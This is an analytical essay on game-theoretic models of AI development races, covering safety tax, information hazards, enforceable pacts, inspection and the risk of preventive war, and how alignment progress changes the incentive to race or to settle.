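Knowledge of any kind makes this race more dangerous, an effect Armstrong and colleagues call an information hazard, meaning harm that comes from true information. Whether each team knows only its own capability or both teams' makes little difference when enmity is 1, but knowing both is slightly safer when enmity is 0.5. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety, and two teams drawn from this range are at least that far apart 44% of the time. At an enmity of 1, the lead has to be at least 1, which happens only 11% of the time.

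Openness loses that advantage if capability matters more. By the paper's formulas, when enmity is 0.5, private knowledge becomes safer than openness once m exceeds about 1.67. Under private knowledge, a dangerous race requires both teams to be weak, and the probability of that falls with the square of m. Under openness, the teams only need to be close in capability, and the probability of that falls more slowly.

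More competitors usually raise the risk. With five teams instead of two, m at 1.5 and enmity at 1, the risk is 70% if they know nothing and 75% in the other two cases. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour mergers between teams. They also suggest that teams share more about their capabilities when enmity and m are low, and keep them secret when either is high. They concede in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach.

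### What a pact would be worth

*Racing to the Precipice* briefly suggests that teams on good terms could agree to abandon the equilibrium when a race is especially dangerous. It does not work out what they would gain, but the payoffs in the model are enough to do so. Two uninformed teams each win half the time, so each expects s/2 + (1 − e)s/2, or s(1 − e/2). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives the same sum for any number of teams, using the average level of safety. If a binding pact made both teams completely safe, each would expect 1 − e/2. The pact is therefore worth

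(1 − s)(1 − e/2)

to each of them. For the two together this is the risk of disaster multiplied by 2 − e, which was also the surplus for the two states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

With an enmity of 1, the pact is worth 0.25 to each team if m is 1, 0.125 if m is 1.5, and nothing if m is 2. Halving the safety tax when m is 1 would therefore remove the incentive to make a deal, but also the need for one, because the teams would choose complete safety anyway. With a slightly smaller reduction, the incentive can disappear while some risk remains. If making and policing the pact lowers the teams' combined payoff by 0.08, as in the simple bargaining model, they no longer gain from it once m reaches 1.84, when the race still has an 8% risk of disaster.

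Alignment research can also make a lack of precautions less dangerous without making precautions any easier to take. In a variation that Armstrong and colleagues did not consider, suppose that a winner with no precautions causes a disaster 80% of the time instead of always. With m at 1.5 and enmity at 1, the reasoning used above then gives a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.75. The risk of disaster rises from 25% to 40% because the teams take fewer precautions, an effect known as risk compensation, and the pact becomes worth 0.2 to each team instead of 0.125. Once a winner with no precautions would cause a disaster less than about 57% of the time, the teams take no precautions at all, and further progress of this kind does reduce the risk.

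So, at least at first, a method that makes safety easier to achieve reduces the pact's value, while one that makes recklessness more survivable can increase it.

If each team knows both teams' capabilities, they no longer gain equally from the pact. The leader still wins under the pact, because full safety takes one point off each team's score. Its safety rises from Δ/e to 1, so it gains 1 − Δ/e, while the laggard gains (1 − e)(1 − Δ/e). With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.25, the leader gains 0.5 and the laggard 0.25. With an enmity of 1, the laggard gains nothing, since the pact only replaces a likely disaster with a certain defeat that it considers just as bad. The leader would have to offer the laggard something more, such as a share of the proceeds.

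Here, a leader with a rival close behind has to run most of the risk itself to stay ahead, so it has the stronger reason to want a truce. This reverses the simple bargaining model, where the race risk was the same whoever led and the leader had the most to gain from racing.

A leader whose known lead is at least e is already completely safe, so neither it nor its rival gains anything from the pact. Information can therefore end the interest in a deal without any progress on alignment. For two uninformed teams with m at 1.5 and enmity e at 1, the pact is worth 0.125 to each. If they then learn that one of them is ahead by 1, it is worth nothing to either.

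### When the better team can lose

In *Racing to the Precipice* the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Real research depends partly on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model, limited it to two states, and gave the state with the lower score some chance of winning. That chance depends on the race's decisiveness, which is how strongly a lead in performance (capability minus safety) affects who wins. The leader's chance of winning is

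1/(1 + exp(−decisiveness × lead)).

With a decisiveness of 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning whatever the states do. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning if decisiveness is 5 and an 88% chance if it is 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win, and the results become those of Armstrong and colleagues.

States usually take more risks in more decisive races, because dropping a precaution improves their chances more. In this model, too, it is never safer for states to know only their own capabilities than to know nothing. Knowing each other's capabilities as well can be safer or more dangerous than knowing only their own, depending on decisiveness. In the paper's main illustration, with m at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, it is safer until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous just above that.

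Emery-Xu and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects of revealing capabilities. States that discover they are far apart compete less, but those that discover they are nearly level cut safety drastically to win. Solving their model for particular gaps shows how the balance between these effects depends on luck. The table gives the risk of disaster when both states know the capability gap and enmity is 0.9.

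| Gap in capability | Decisiveness 5 | Unlimited decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 44% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If the smallest lead decides the race, states that know they are level keep cutting precautions to get ahead of each other until none are left. Luck makes this much less tempting, because giving up a little safety only slightly improves the chance of winning. But luck also lets a state that is behind win, and such a state takes few precautions. A state that is behind by 1 can never win a perfectly decisive race, but it wins 16% of the time when decisiveness is 5. Luck still makes openness safer overall, because openness does the most harm when states are level.

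When a state knows only its own position, its behavior depends less on luck. A weak state keeps taking risks because it cannot see that it is hopelessly behind. But it also cannot see when the race is close, which would encourage it to take more risks, so secrecy is safer in some highly decisive races.

The two papers therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. Armstrong and colleagues had already found that openness could be safer than private knowledge when enmity and m were low. Even with unlimited decisiveness, their formulas give about 49% for both openness and private knowledge at the values Emery-Xu and colleagues used in their illustration. The later paper adds that openness is safer over a much wider range once luck plays a part.

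Emery-Xu and colleagues also change who can cause a disaster. In the earlier model only the winner can, but in theirs the loser's carelessness can contribute too, as it would if both states tested dangerous systems along the way. Each state then bears less of the consequences of its own choices, so it spends less on safety. In the uninformed race with m at 1.5, enmity at 1 and unlimited decisiveness, the risk of disaster is 25% if only the winner's safety matters and about 63% if both states' safety matters equally. In the second case, a pact would be worth 0.31 to each state instead of 0.125, and m would have to reach 4 instead of 2 before the pact lost all its value.

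The argument that progress on alignment removes the reason for a deal assumes that only the winner of the race is dangerous. That seems too optimistic, because a laggard a few months behind could well have a system able to escape its control. If laggards can be dangerous too, the safety tax has to fall much further before rivals will choose to be safe without a deal.

### How decisive the AI race is

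Nobody can measure decisiveness directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology refines an existing one, and low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. The developer with the most computing power will probably reach transformative AI first if known methods only need more computing power, but a smaller laboratory might get there first if a new idea is needed. AI that speeds up AI research could also turn a small lead into a large one, which would make the race more decisive than current gaps suggest.

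Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible. American spending on the bomb rose to 0.4% of GDP by 1944, and the Manhattan Project went ahead with its first test even though the physicist Edward Teller and others still had some fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. On this account, openness that is harmless early in a race may become dangerous near the end. Exaggerated confidence has a similar effect, because states that believe they are close to finishing and know how to get there will cut safety whether or not they are right.

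Roussel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about uncertainty. In their model, the pressure to race is greatest when the states are nearly level, and it increases when they are confident that superintelligence is achievable. Moderate uncertainty makes pausing rational in more conditions, since neither state can be sure that a sprint would win. But in some cases, a leader well ahead chooses to pause and the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. In both models, a known gap makes the leader more careful. It makes the laggard less inclined to race only if the laggard believes that it cannot win, or that a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh the chance of winning.

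### What past races show

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four cases from the Cold War:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | South African nuclear programme: low risk | American missile build-up: high risk |
| Public knowledge | Space race: high risk | Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 the United States, which had 40, learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the dangerous build-up might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly shown how many missiles it had.

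That may be right about the beginning of the build-up, but a programme that starts from fear of a rival can continue after the truth about the rival is known. The United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, and most of the growth came after it had discovered that it was far ahead. By the model's logic, the discovery should have calmed it. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, note that the Manhattan Project also continued to take unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

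The other cases fit more loosely. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed both sides that they were close, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without provoking a race, but its capability was never close to that of the superpowers, so it is a strange example of a small gap. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states gave up the bomb in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology. They knew they were far behind, but they also feared international retaliation, so it is unclear how much each motive mattered. Neither the four cases nor the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han compare the same race with and without the information.

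The better documented danger is overestimating a rival. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution largely on wrong assessments of German and Soviet progress. It argues that AI carries a similar danger because Western observers have tended to overestimate China. It cites the alarm over the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose performance was predictable from existing trends, according to later analysis. It recommends that a government AI project spend heavily on intelligence about China's actual progress. In the models, this intelligence would help if it revealed a comfortable lead and do harm if it revealed a close race, and the government can't know in advance which it will find.

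### Facts about capability and facts about alignment

Sharing alignment knowledge with rivals is different from revealing capability to them. In *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, Bostrom (2017) considers openness about safety measures and goals plausibly beneficial. He worries more about openness about source code, science and possibly capability, because it could make the race closer around the time advanced AI arrives. The winner might then be unable to use any safety method that causes delay or reduces performance.

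*Racing to the Precipice* supports the first half of this distinction. Suppose rivals share a method that halves the safety tax, so that m rises from 1.5 to 3, and enmity is 1. The risk falls from 25% to zero if the teams know nothing, from 50% to 15% if each knows only its own capability, and from 52% to 30% if each also knows its rival's. Sharing the method lowers the risk in every case, whereas news about capability may raise or lower it depending on the capability gap, the enmity and how decisive the race is. The method also makes a pact less valuable in every case, but the teams are safer even without one.

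If the leader finds a method that makes safety take less effort, sharing it can lead to a much higher risk of disaster than keeping it. The method leaves more effort for winning, so it is partly a gain in capability, and sharing it makes the laggard a stronger competitor. Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2. Without the method, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk is 60%. If the leader alone has a method that reduces the effort safety takes by a quarter, a calculation like the one for Δ/e gives a safety level of 0.8 and a risk of 20%. If it shares the method, its safety level is 0.53 and the risk is 47%, which is still lower than without the method.

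That result depends on the leader being certain to win. If the laggard might win, or might cause a disaster while competing, its precautions matter and the case for sharing is stronger. The complication disappears even in the original model when enmity is 1, because the laggard then doesn't care how safely the leader would win. A leader deciding whether to publish a safety method therefore has to judge how secure its lead in capability is.

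In practice, safety research also overlaps with work that could help a rival in other ways. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines four areas of safety research and warns that cooperation can advance a rival's capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the rival opportunities to do harm. For example, people who design tests of whether a model can help someone build biological or nuclear weapons need to know a good deal about those weapons.

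Evidence of danger is another kind of fact about alignment, and the argument for sharing it is simpler. If the two uninformed teams, with m at 1.5 and enmity at 1, believe that a careless winner causes a disaster 80% of the time, they choose a safety level of 0.5. If a careless winner in fact always causes one, the true risk of disaster is 50%, and telling the teams the truth halves it to 25%. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a state lowers its own safety when its rival minds disaster less, so persuading the less worried rival makes both more careful. However, a laggard has a motive to exaggerate the danger to a leader. Evidence that the leader can reproduce in its own laboratory would be harder to dismiss than a warning.

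Rivals who want a settlement still have reason to reveal their capabilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that hidden internal capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Rivals also need to see what the other side is doing, not only how capable it is. In an earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms could both race until disaster if each would be too slow to learn that the other had stopped. Faster detection usually helped, but at intermediate levels of trust it could backfire because each firm preferred to wait for proof that its rival had stopped before stopping itself.

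A gap in capability can even be the basis for a deal. In *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The deal is self-enforcing, but when the rewards for being first are high, it prevents a race only for some sizes of gap. To find out whether such a deal is possible, rivals would have to reveal their positions and risk learning that they are level.

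## When rivals can sustain an agreement to go slower

A deal can benefit both sides and still fail because each would gain by breaking it. No court could enforce an agreement between Washington and Beijing to slow AI development, so each would have to expect to lose more by cheating than it gained. The usual punishment for cheating is a return to racing. When racing becomes less risky, the deal becomes less valuable, as in the simple bargaining model, and this punishment also becomes milder.

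### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), knowing how capable its rival is. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a steady speed g that is less than 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. While that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, meaning a chance per year of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Unless a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate a and shrink with its rival's capability at a lower rate b.

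The hazard can increase with the distance above the threshold, but the reasoning is easiest to follow if it has the same value, h, everywhere above it. Suppose both firms are at the threshold. If they pace themselves, developing only as fast as the threshold rises, their profits grow at g(a − b) a year without any risk. If they race, their profits grow at a − b until a disaster ends them. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

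h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b).

Below that level, no permanent agreement to go slower can last. A firm that races alone creates the same hazard as two racing firms, because the hazard depends only on the more capable firm. It also earns at least as much as it would in a race between two, because the worst its rival can do is keep up.

Above that level, both pacing and racing can last. A leader at the threshold can keep everyone safe by slowing down, but only until its rival catches up, so its best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do then. In one of the paper's examples, a leader with a small lead earns 0.345 by racing and 0.340 by slowing down if the rival will race on after drawing level. By the same calculation, slowing down earns 0.370 if the rival will instead pace itself. Racing by both firms stops being an equilibrium only when h is above (1 − g)a, where even a short period of safety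 is worth losing the lead.

The range of hazards between the two cutoffs is (1 − g)b wide. It widens as each firm's progress hurts the other more, and more then depends on trust.

Suppose, for illustration, that a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 40% and lowers its rival's by 30%, both as continuous rates. The threshold rises at half of full speed, and the firms discount future profits at 20% a year. The two cutoffs are then 5% and 20% a year. The next table shows the model's solution for these values, with leads measured in time at full speed.

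| Hazard above the threshold, per year | What can last | Largest lead the leader will give up | Longest delay before a rival sees progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Racing | None | None |
| 6% | Racing or pacing | 3 months | 5 months |
| 10% | Racing or pacing | 14 months | 2.4 years |
| 15% | Racing or pacing | 2.7 years | 5.9 years |
| 25% | Pacing | Any | Any |

The third column matters because pacing here means the leader lets its rival catch up. At a hazard of 10%, a leader more than 14 months ahead would rather race forever than pace. The model doesn't include payments between the firms or a promise to preserve the gap, either of which might make a leader more willing to pace.

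The last column comes from a version of the model in which firms see only what their rivals have deployed. A firm can then race in secret and gain a lasting lead before its rival responds. If alignment research lowers the hazard from 10% to 6%, the longest detection delay at which the agreement can hold falls from more than two years to about five months. Sustaining the agreement would therefore require much faster inspection if the technology were safer. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten the delay.

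### Two kinds of progress on safety

A lower hazard makes racing more attractive, but a faster-rising threshold makes pacing more attractive, because a firm that paces itself then gives up less growth. With a constant hazard, the incentives depend only on h/(1 − g), where h is the hazard and g is the threshold's speed as a fraction of full speed. If a discovery halves h, the incentives stay the same only if 1 − g also halves, for instance because g rises from one half to three quarters.

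Better containment of misaligned systems would probably lower h, while automating alignment research would raise g. Both are progress on alignment, but they have opposite effects on the agreement. Faster safety research doesn't guarantee restraint. In a version of the model where the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, both firms may still race even if the threshold rises almost as fast as they can develop.

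A one-time breakthrough that raises the threshold doesn't weaken an existing agreement, because firms that were pacing themselves can race safely up to the new threshold and then resume pacing themselves. It may also make firms already far above the threshold willing to stop. With the figures used in the table and a hazard of 10%, two equally capable firms will pause for up to 2.3 years while the threshold catches up, but will race on if the wait would be longer. A breakthrough that shortens the wait from four years to two could therefore make an agreement possible.

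The result that low risk leads to endless racing therefore concerns the hazard, and only some alignment research lowers the hazard without also raising the threshold.

### How much depends on the assumptions

In the model, both firms know where the threshold is and agree that everything below it is perfectly safe, whereas real rivals would argue about both. The threshold also rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, so neither can neglect safety research to save money. In the version with secret progress, a system creates no risk until its developer deploys it, although in reality a company could lose control of a system it was only using internally.

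Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms lose only their profits in a disaster, which may make cooperation look harder than it is. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to society, and the simple model suggests the same.

The most profitable agreement for the firms is not necessarily safe either. With the illustrative figures and a hazard of 10%, both firms can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing. Each accepts the danger during the other's turn in exchange for a profitable turn of its own.

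Two months earlier, in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh had assumed instead that a firm that stops can never restart, and that the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. If the firms can see each other stop, they both stop by the time the hazard equals the proportional gain in profit from going further. Suppose another year of development always raises profits by 20%, and the annual hazard rises by 5 percentage points for each year of development. The firms then stop after four years, with a total risk of 33%. If alignment research halves the hazard at every level, they stop after eight years, with a total risk of 55%.

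Risk compensation has weakened their restraint without ending it.

### Why laboratories go too fast

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan divides the reasons for excessive speed into three parts. Another month of delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, which lowers the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole race). Gan calculates how large this reduction must be for a laboratory to accept the delay.

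Three laboratories that follow a common rule on how much computing power goes into capability research will accept a month's delay if it removes at least 0.25 percentage points of hazard. That reduction offsets discounting, the loss in value from receiving the same benefits later. A laboratory acting alone counts only a third of the hazard it creates, because the other two bear the rest, so it needs a reduction three times as large, or 0.75 points. The extra 0.5 points is the hazard externality. Delay also weakens the laboratory's position in the contest for commercial leadership, where each month of head start improves its odds against a rival by about 8%. This adds another 7.5 points to the reduction it needs.

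The table gives results for Gan's main scenario and a lower-risk one. The last row, calculated from the paper's payoff formula, shows what the laboratories gain from a common rule as a share of what they would earn together from immediate and certain success.

| | 75% risk in the race | 25% risk in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting, points a month | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality, points a month | 0.5 | 0.5 |
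| Contest, points a month | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| Risk without the contest | 12% | 10% |
| Risk without the hazard externality | 33% | 8% |
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Laboratories' gain from a common rule | 55% | 14% |

The lower risk reduces the gain by three quarters, in line with the simple bargaining model. The sizes of the three parts are less informative than they look. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The 7.5 points are what discounting and the externality leave unexplained, so they don't measure how fierce competition is. Gan also weakens the contest in the low-risk scenario to keep the laboratories at the same speed, which is why the temptation to race appears to fall with the risk.

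It is more useful to hold the contest fixed and raise only the productivity of safety research. A 25% increase would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept to the same speed, but they speed up, so the risk falls only to 66%. Under a common rule it is about 5%. Even if safety research became twice as productive, the risk would be 44% in the race and 3.5% under the rule. In this model, alignment research has to improve a great deal before an agreement on speed stops being worthwhile.

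A voluntary limit still fails in Gan's model. If one laboratory almost stops its capability research, the others reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. But each laboratory in the model chooses one level of research for the whole race, so none can punish a cheat by speeding up later. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can do this, which is how they sustain an agreement that Gan's laboratories would break.

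Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that six American companies signed in September 2026, and predicts that it will not slow them down because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. An ideal form of open source, in which every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, would do more, because no laboratory could get ahead and each would bear the full hazard of its own research. In practice, publication comes with delays, and it would also help foreign rivals.

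### A pause between two countries

The United States or China could secretly cheat on a pact between them. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models this problem with a leader and a follower six months behind. Both agree to pause capability research for three years while continuing safety research. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly breaks the agreement and the other fails to respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6.

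Inspectors can deter cheating with a 32% chance of catching a breach in time, because a country that cheats can then expect 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no more than it gets by complying. Detection is timely if it comes before the follower catches up with the paused leader. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, but only 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two, because both countries keep adding computing power that a secret programme could use. Inspections must therefore become more intensive, and in the example, after 19 months they cost more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of inspection extends the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the beginning.

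The example assumes a 40% risk of catastrophe if both countries race, 20% if only one does and 10% if neither does. If alignment research lowers only the risk when both race, to 30%, Gan's formulas imply that the pause can last about 6 months instead of 19, because racing is now a better alternative to the pause and a milder punishment for breaking it. If the countries instead commit to equal safety research during the pause, and this lowers the risk when neither races to 6.8%, the pause can last more than 25 months. As in the simple bargaining model, alignment progress helps the agreement if the countries can use that progress only by keeping the agreement.

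A very high race risk can also keep an agreement from holding. Gan tries the risks from the laboratory model, in which a race between the two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leader catches the follower cheating, it would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably kill everyone. The follower knows this, so no amount of inspection deters it. After six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough that the leader's threat to join it is believable, and the agreement can hold from then until a little after month 10. With a race risk of 28%, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause is worth so little that the countries stop paying for inspections almost at once.

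Gan has no evidence for how much the governments value survival and control, and chose the numbers for illustration, so these durations are not forecasts. The example also treats being overtaken as decisive, but a follower that cheated in the simulation would gain only a temporary lead and still finish second. A government would be tempted to cheat only if it could use that lead for something important.

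### Trading knowledge for restraint

*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from 2022 by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, describes a pact between two states in which the leader continues its research and the laggard stops. In each period, either state can fund research, which may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both. Any new discovery at the frontier may be transformative AI, which ends the race. Under the pact, whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either state breaks the terms, both can go back to racing.

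Under the pact, the laggard receives tested technology without the cost of research, while the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first and suffers fewer accidents. Whether both prefer this to racing depends on how far apart they are. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will accept the pact, or give up if there isn't one. If they are worth more, a laggard without a pact keeps racing however far behind it is. A leader mainly worried about losing will then share its knowledge only with a laggard close enough to threaten it, and the laggard will accept only if it is far enough behind to doubt its chances. In one example, the pact works only when the gap is two discoveries. With a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race, and with a gap of three or more, the leader prefers not to share.

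A large prize makes this pact possible. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing in the same example from 4 to 1 per period, the laggard accepts whatever the gap, but the leader has too little to fear and won't share at all. In Gan's laboratory model, a larger prize instead makes everyone race harder, because the laboratories have nothing to trade.

Paying a laggard to stay out of the race can be a less reliable way to sustain an agreement than sharing knowledge with it. If the leader pays, the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the money. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep honouring the agreement.

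Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union at first wanted only a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. They added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology after other states objected, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build a bomb within a decade. That fits the model, but the model leaves out a weakness in the bargain. Some studies have found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, and a laggard in AI might likewise learn something from the technology it receives that helps it develop the technology it had promised not to pursue.

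In this model, accidents are harmful but survivable, and transformative AI itself poses no danger. Safer research weakens the pact by giving the leader less reason to keep a distant laggard out of the race. It also makes secret research more attractive to the laggard, partly because fewer accidents mean less chance of exposure. If alignment makes transformative AI more valuable to its owner, a leader with a close rival may become willing to share when it wasn't before, but the rival may also become less willing to stop.

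### Whether one careless programme is as dangerous as two

In all of these models, a lower risk from racing tends to make restraint harder to sustain, other things equal. When the risk is very high, firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model pace themselves without needing any threat, whereas countries in Gan's model cannot deter each other until the risk falls.

The models reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about a party that cheats alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the cheater faces the full risk of a race, because the risk depends only on the most capable system. In Gan's main example, the cheater faces half the risk that two racing countries would, and gains complete control if it survives. Cheating can therefore remain tempting even when an open race would be close to suicidal. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems better if the main danger is the most advanced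 system escaping control, and Gan's if every additional programme is another chance for something to go wrong.

In Gan's version, private progress on alignment is also a problem for the agreement. If a breakthrough lowered the risk of a lone breakout from 20% to 12% and changed nothing else, the pause in the main example could last only about 7 months instead of 19. A country that had secretly learned to align its own systems would have an unusually strong reason to cheat, and its rival might not know that anything had changed.

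## The case against racing when loss of control is set aside

A country that had solved alignment would still have to worry about what its rivals might do to stop it and who at home would command the finished system, because both problems can arise even if the AI does as it is told.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) address people who want the United States to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, before China does. These people assume that the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and act rationally to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman grant both points and argue that these assumptions make a race self-defeating.

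The first argument against racing is that it could start a war. A decisive advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival would see the leader's project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. The rival might not attack if it didn't understand what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing either. It might also hold back if it expected to win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. The leader could try to hide the project, but this would be very hard at the necessary scale. Better security would stop the rival from erasing the lead by stealing the leader's work, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack.

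The second argument against racing is loss of control. A system that could defeat every other military and every other AI would probably have improved very fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. The last argument is the threat to the winner's own political order. Whoever commanded such a system, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

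Perfect alignment would remove only the loss of control.

### What the risk of war adds

Let w be the probability that racing leads to a ruinous war, which leaves both rivals with nothing, and suppose that a settlement removes this risk. Racing is then worth (1 − r)(1 − w) to the two together, and the surplus from settling is

r − k + w(1 − r).

| | w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous race (r = 0.40, k = 0.10) | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
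| Safer race (r = 0.10, k = 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| No misalignment risk | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In the safer race, a 10% risk of war raises the surplus from 0.05 to 0.14. That is more than the 0.08 needed to make and police a deal, so the deal is worth having again. With the same risk of war, it is still just worth having if there is no misalignment risk. The risk of war also adds slightly more to the surplus as the technology gets safer, because there is more likely to be a prize for war to destroy. But this doesn't make up for the fall in the race risk. With a 10% risk of war, moving from the dangerous race to the safer one still cuts the surplus from 0.36 to 0.14.

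The case against racing also depends on the settlement preventing the war. If the settlement only halved a 10% risk of war, the surplus without misalignment would be 0.05, too little to cover the cost. The United States and China have other disputes they could fight over, above all Taiwan, and a pact on AI would leave most of them unresolved.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of w. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that writers on preventive war over AI differ widely about how likely it is. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, though the players didn't face the real losses of war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science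 fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. Chinese scepticism may lower the risk further. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, more of the influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that language models will scale to superintelligence.

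But governments have run very large risks of war before. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would escalate to nuclear war at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. This suggests that w could be high in a crisis, but also that a government may accept a high w when it thinks its security requires it. The risk of war would then be a weaker motive for settling than the table implies.

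### Whether alignment makes a first strike more likely

A laggard might hope that a project with unreliable AI will stall, or that its developers will become too afraid to continue. It can no longer hope for this if the leader's AI reliably does what it is told. Progress on alignment could therefore give the laggard more reason to strike first, and so raise w.

This is less obvious than it sounds. The states in Katzke and Futerman's argument consider domination by a rival as bad as a loss of control, so a laggard of this kind has as much to fear from a reckless project as from a competent one. Suppose it can wreck the leader's project and restart the race on level terms, with a probability q that the attack becomes a ruinous war. Attacking is worth (1 − q)(1 − r)/2 to the laggard, and racing on is worth (1 − r)(1 − p), where p is the leader's chance of winning. The race risk, r, reduces both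 by the same proportion and drops out of the comparison. The attack is worthwhile if

q < 2p − 1.

If the leader has a 70% chance of winning, the laggard attacks when it thinks the risk of a ruinous war is below 40%. If the leader has a 90% chance, the laggard attacks when it thinks that risk is below 80%. An alignment method that both sides have doesn't change the leader's chance of winning, so it doesn't make an attack more tempting. A method that only the leader has could make an attack more tempting by letting the leader drop slow precautions and pull further ahead. So could a method that makes a hesitant leader willing to finish a system it would otherwise have abandoned.

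If an attack would permanently stop both programmes, shared progress on alignment even discourages it, because the laggard would give up its chance of winning a safer race. The exception is a laggard that would rather see everyone ruined than be dominated. It considers a rival's success worse than a rival's accident, so in its case the original fear is justified.

So the claim that alignment raises w applies mostly to private alignment. That gives a leader some reason to share its methods. Rendall and colleagues emphasise a different reason, that no state wants its rivals to lose control. They point to the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They also think a preventive attack would be especially likely if a rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Sharing an alignment method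 would do little to reduce that danger.

### Whether a confident leader can reassure its rival

A leader that expects to win and to control what it builds can gain by sharing the prize if doing so prevents a war. Suppose it has a 90% chance of winning, there is no misalignment risk, and w is 0.3. Its expected value from racing is 0.63. Promising the laggard a tenth of the prize would raise that to 0.81 if the promise prevented the war.

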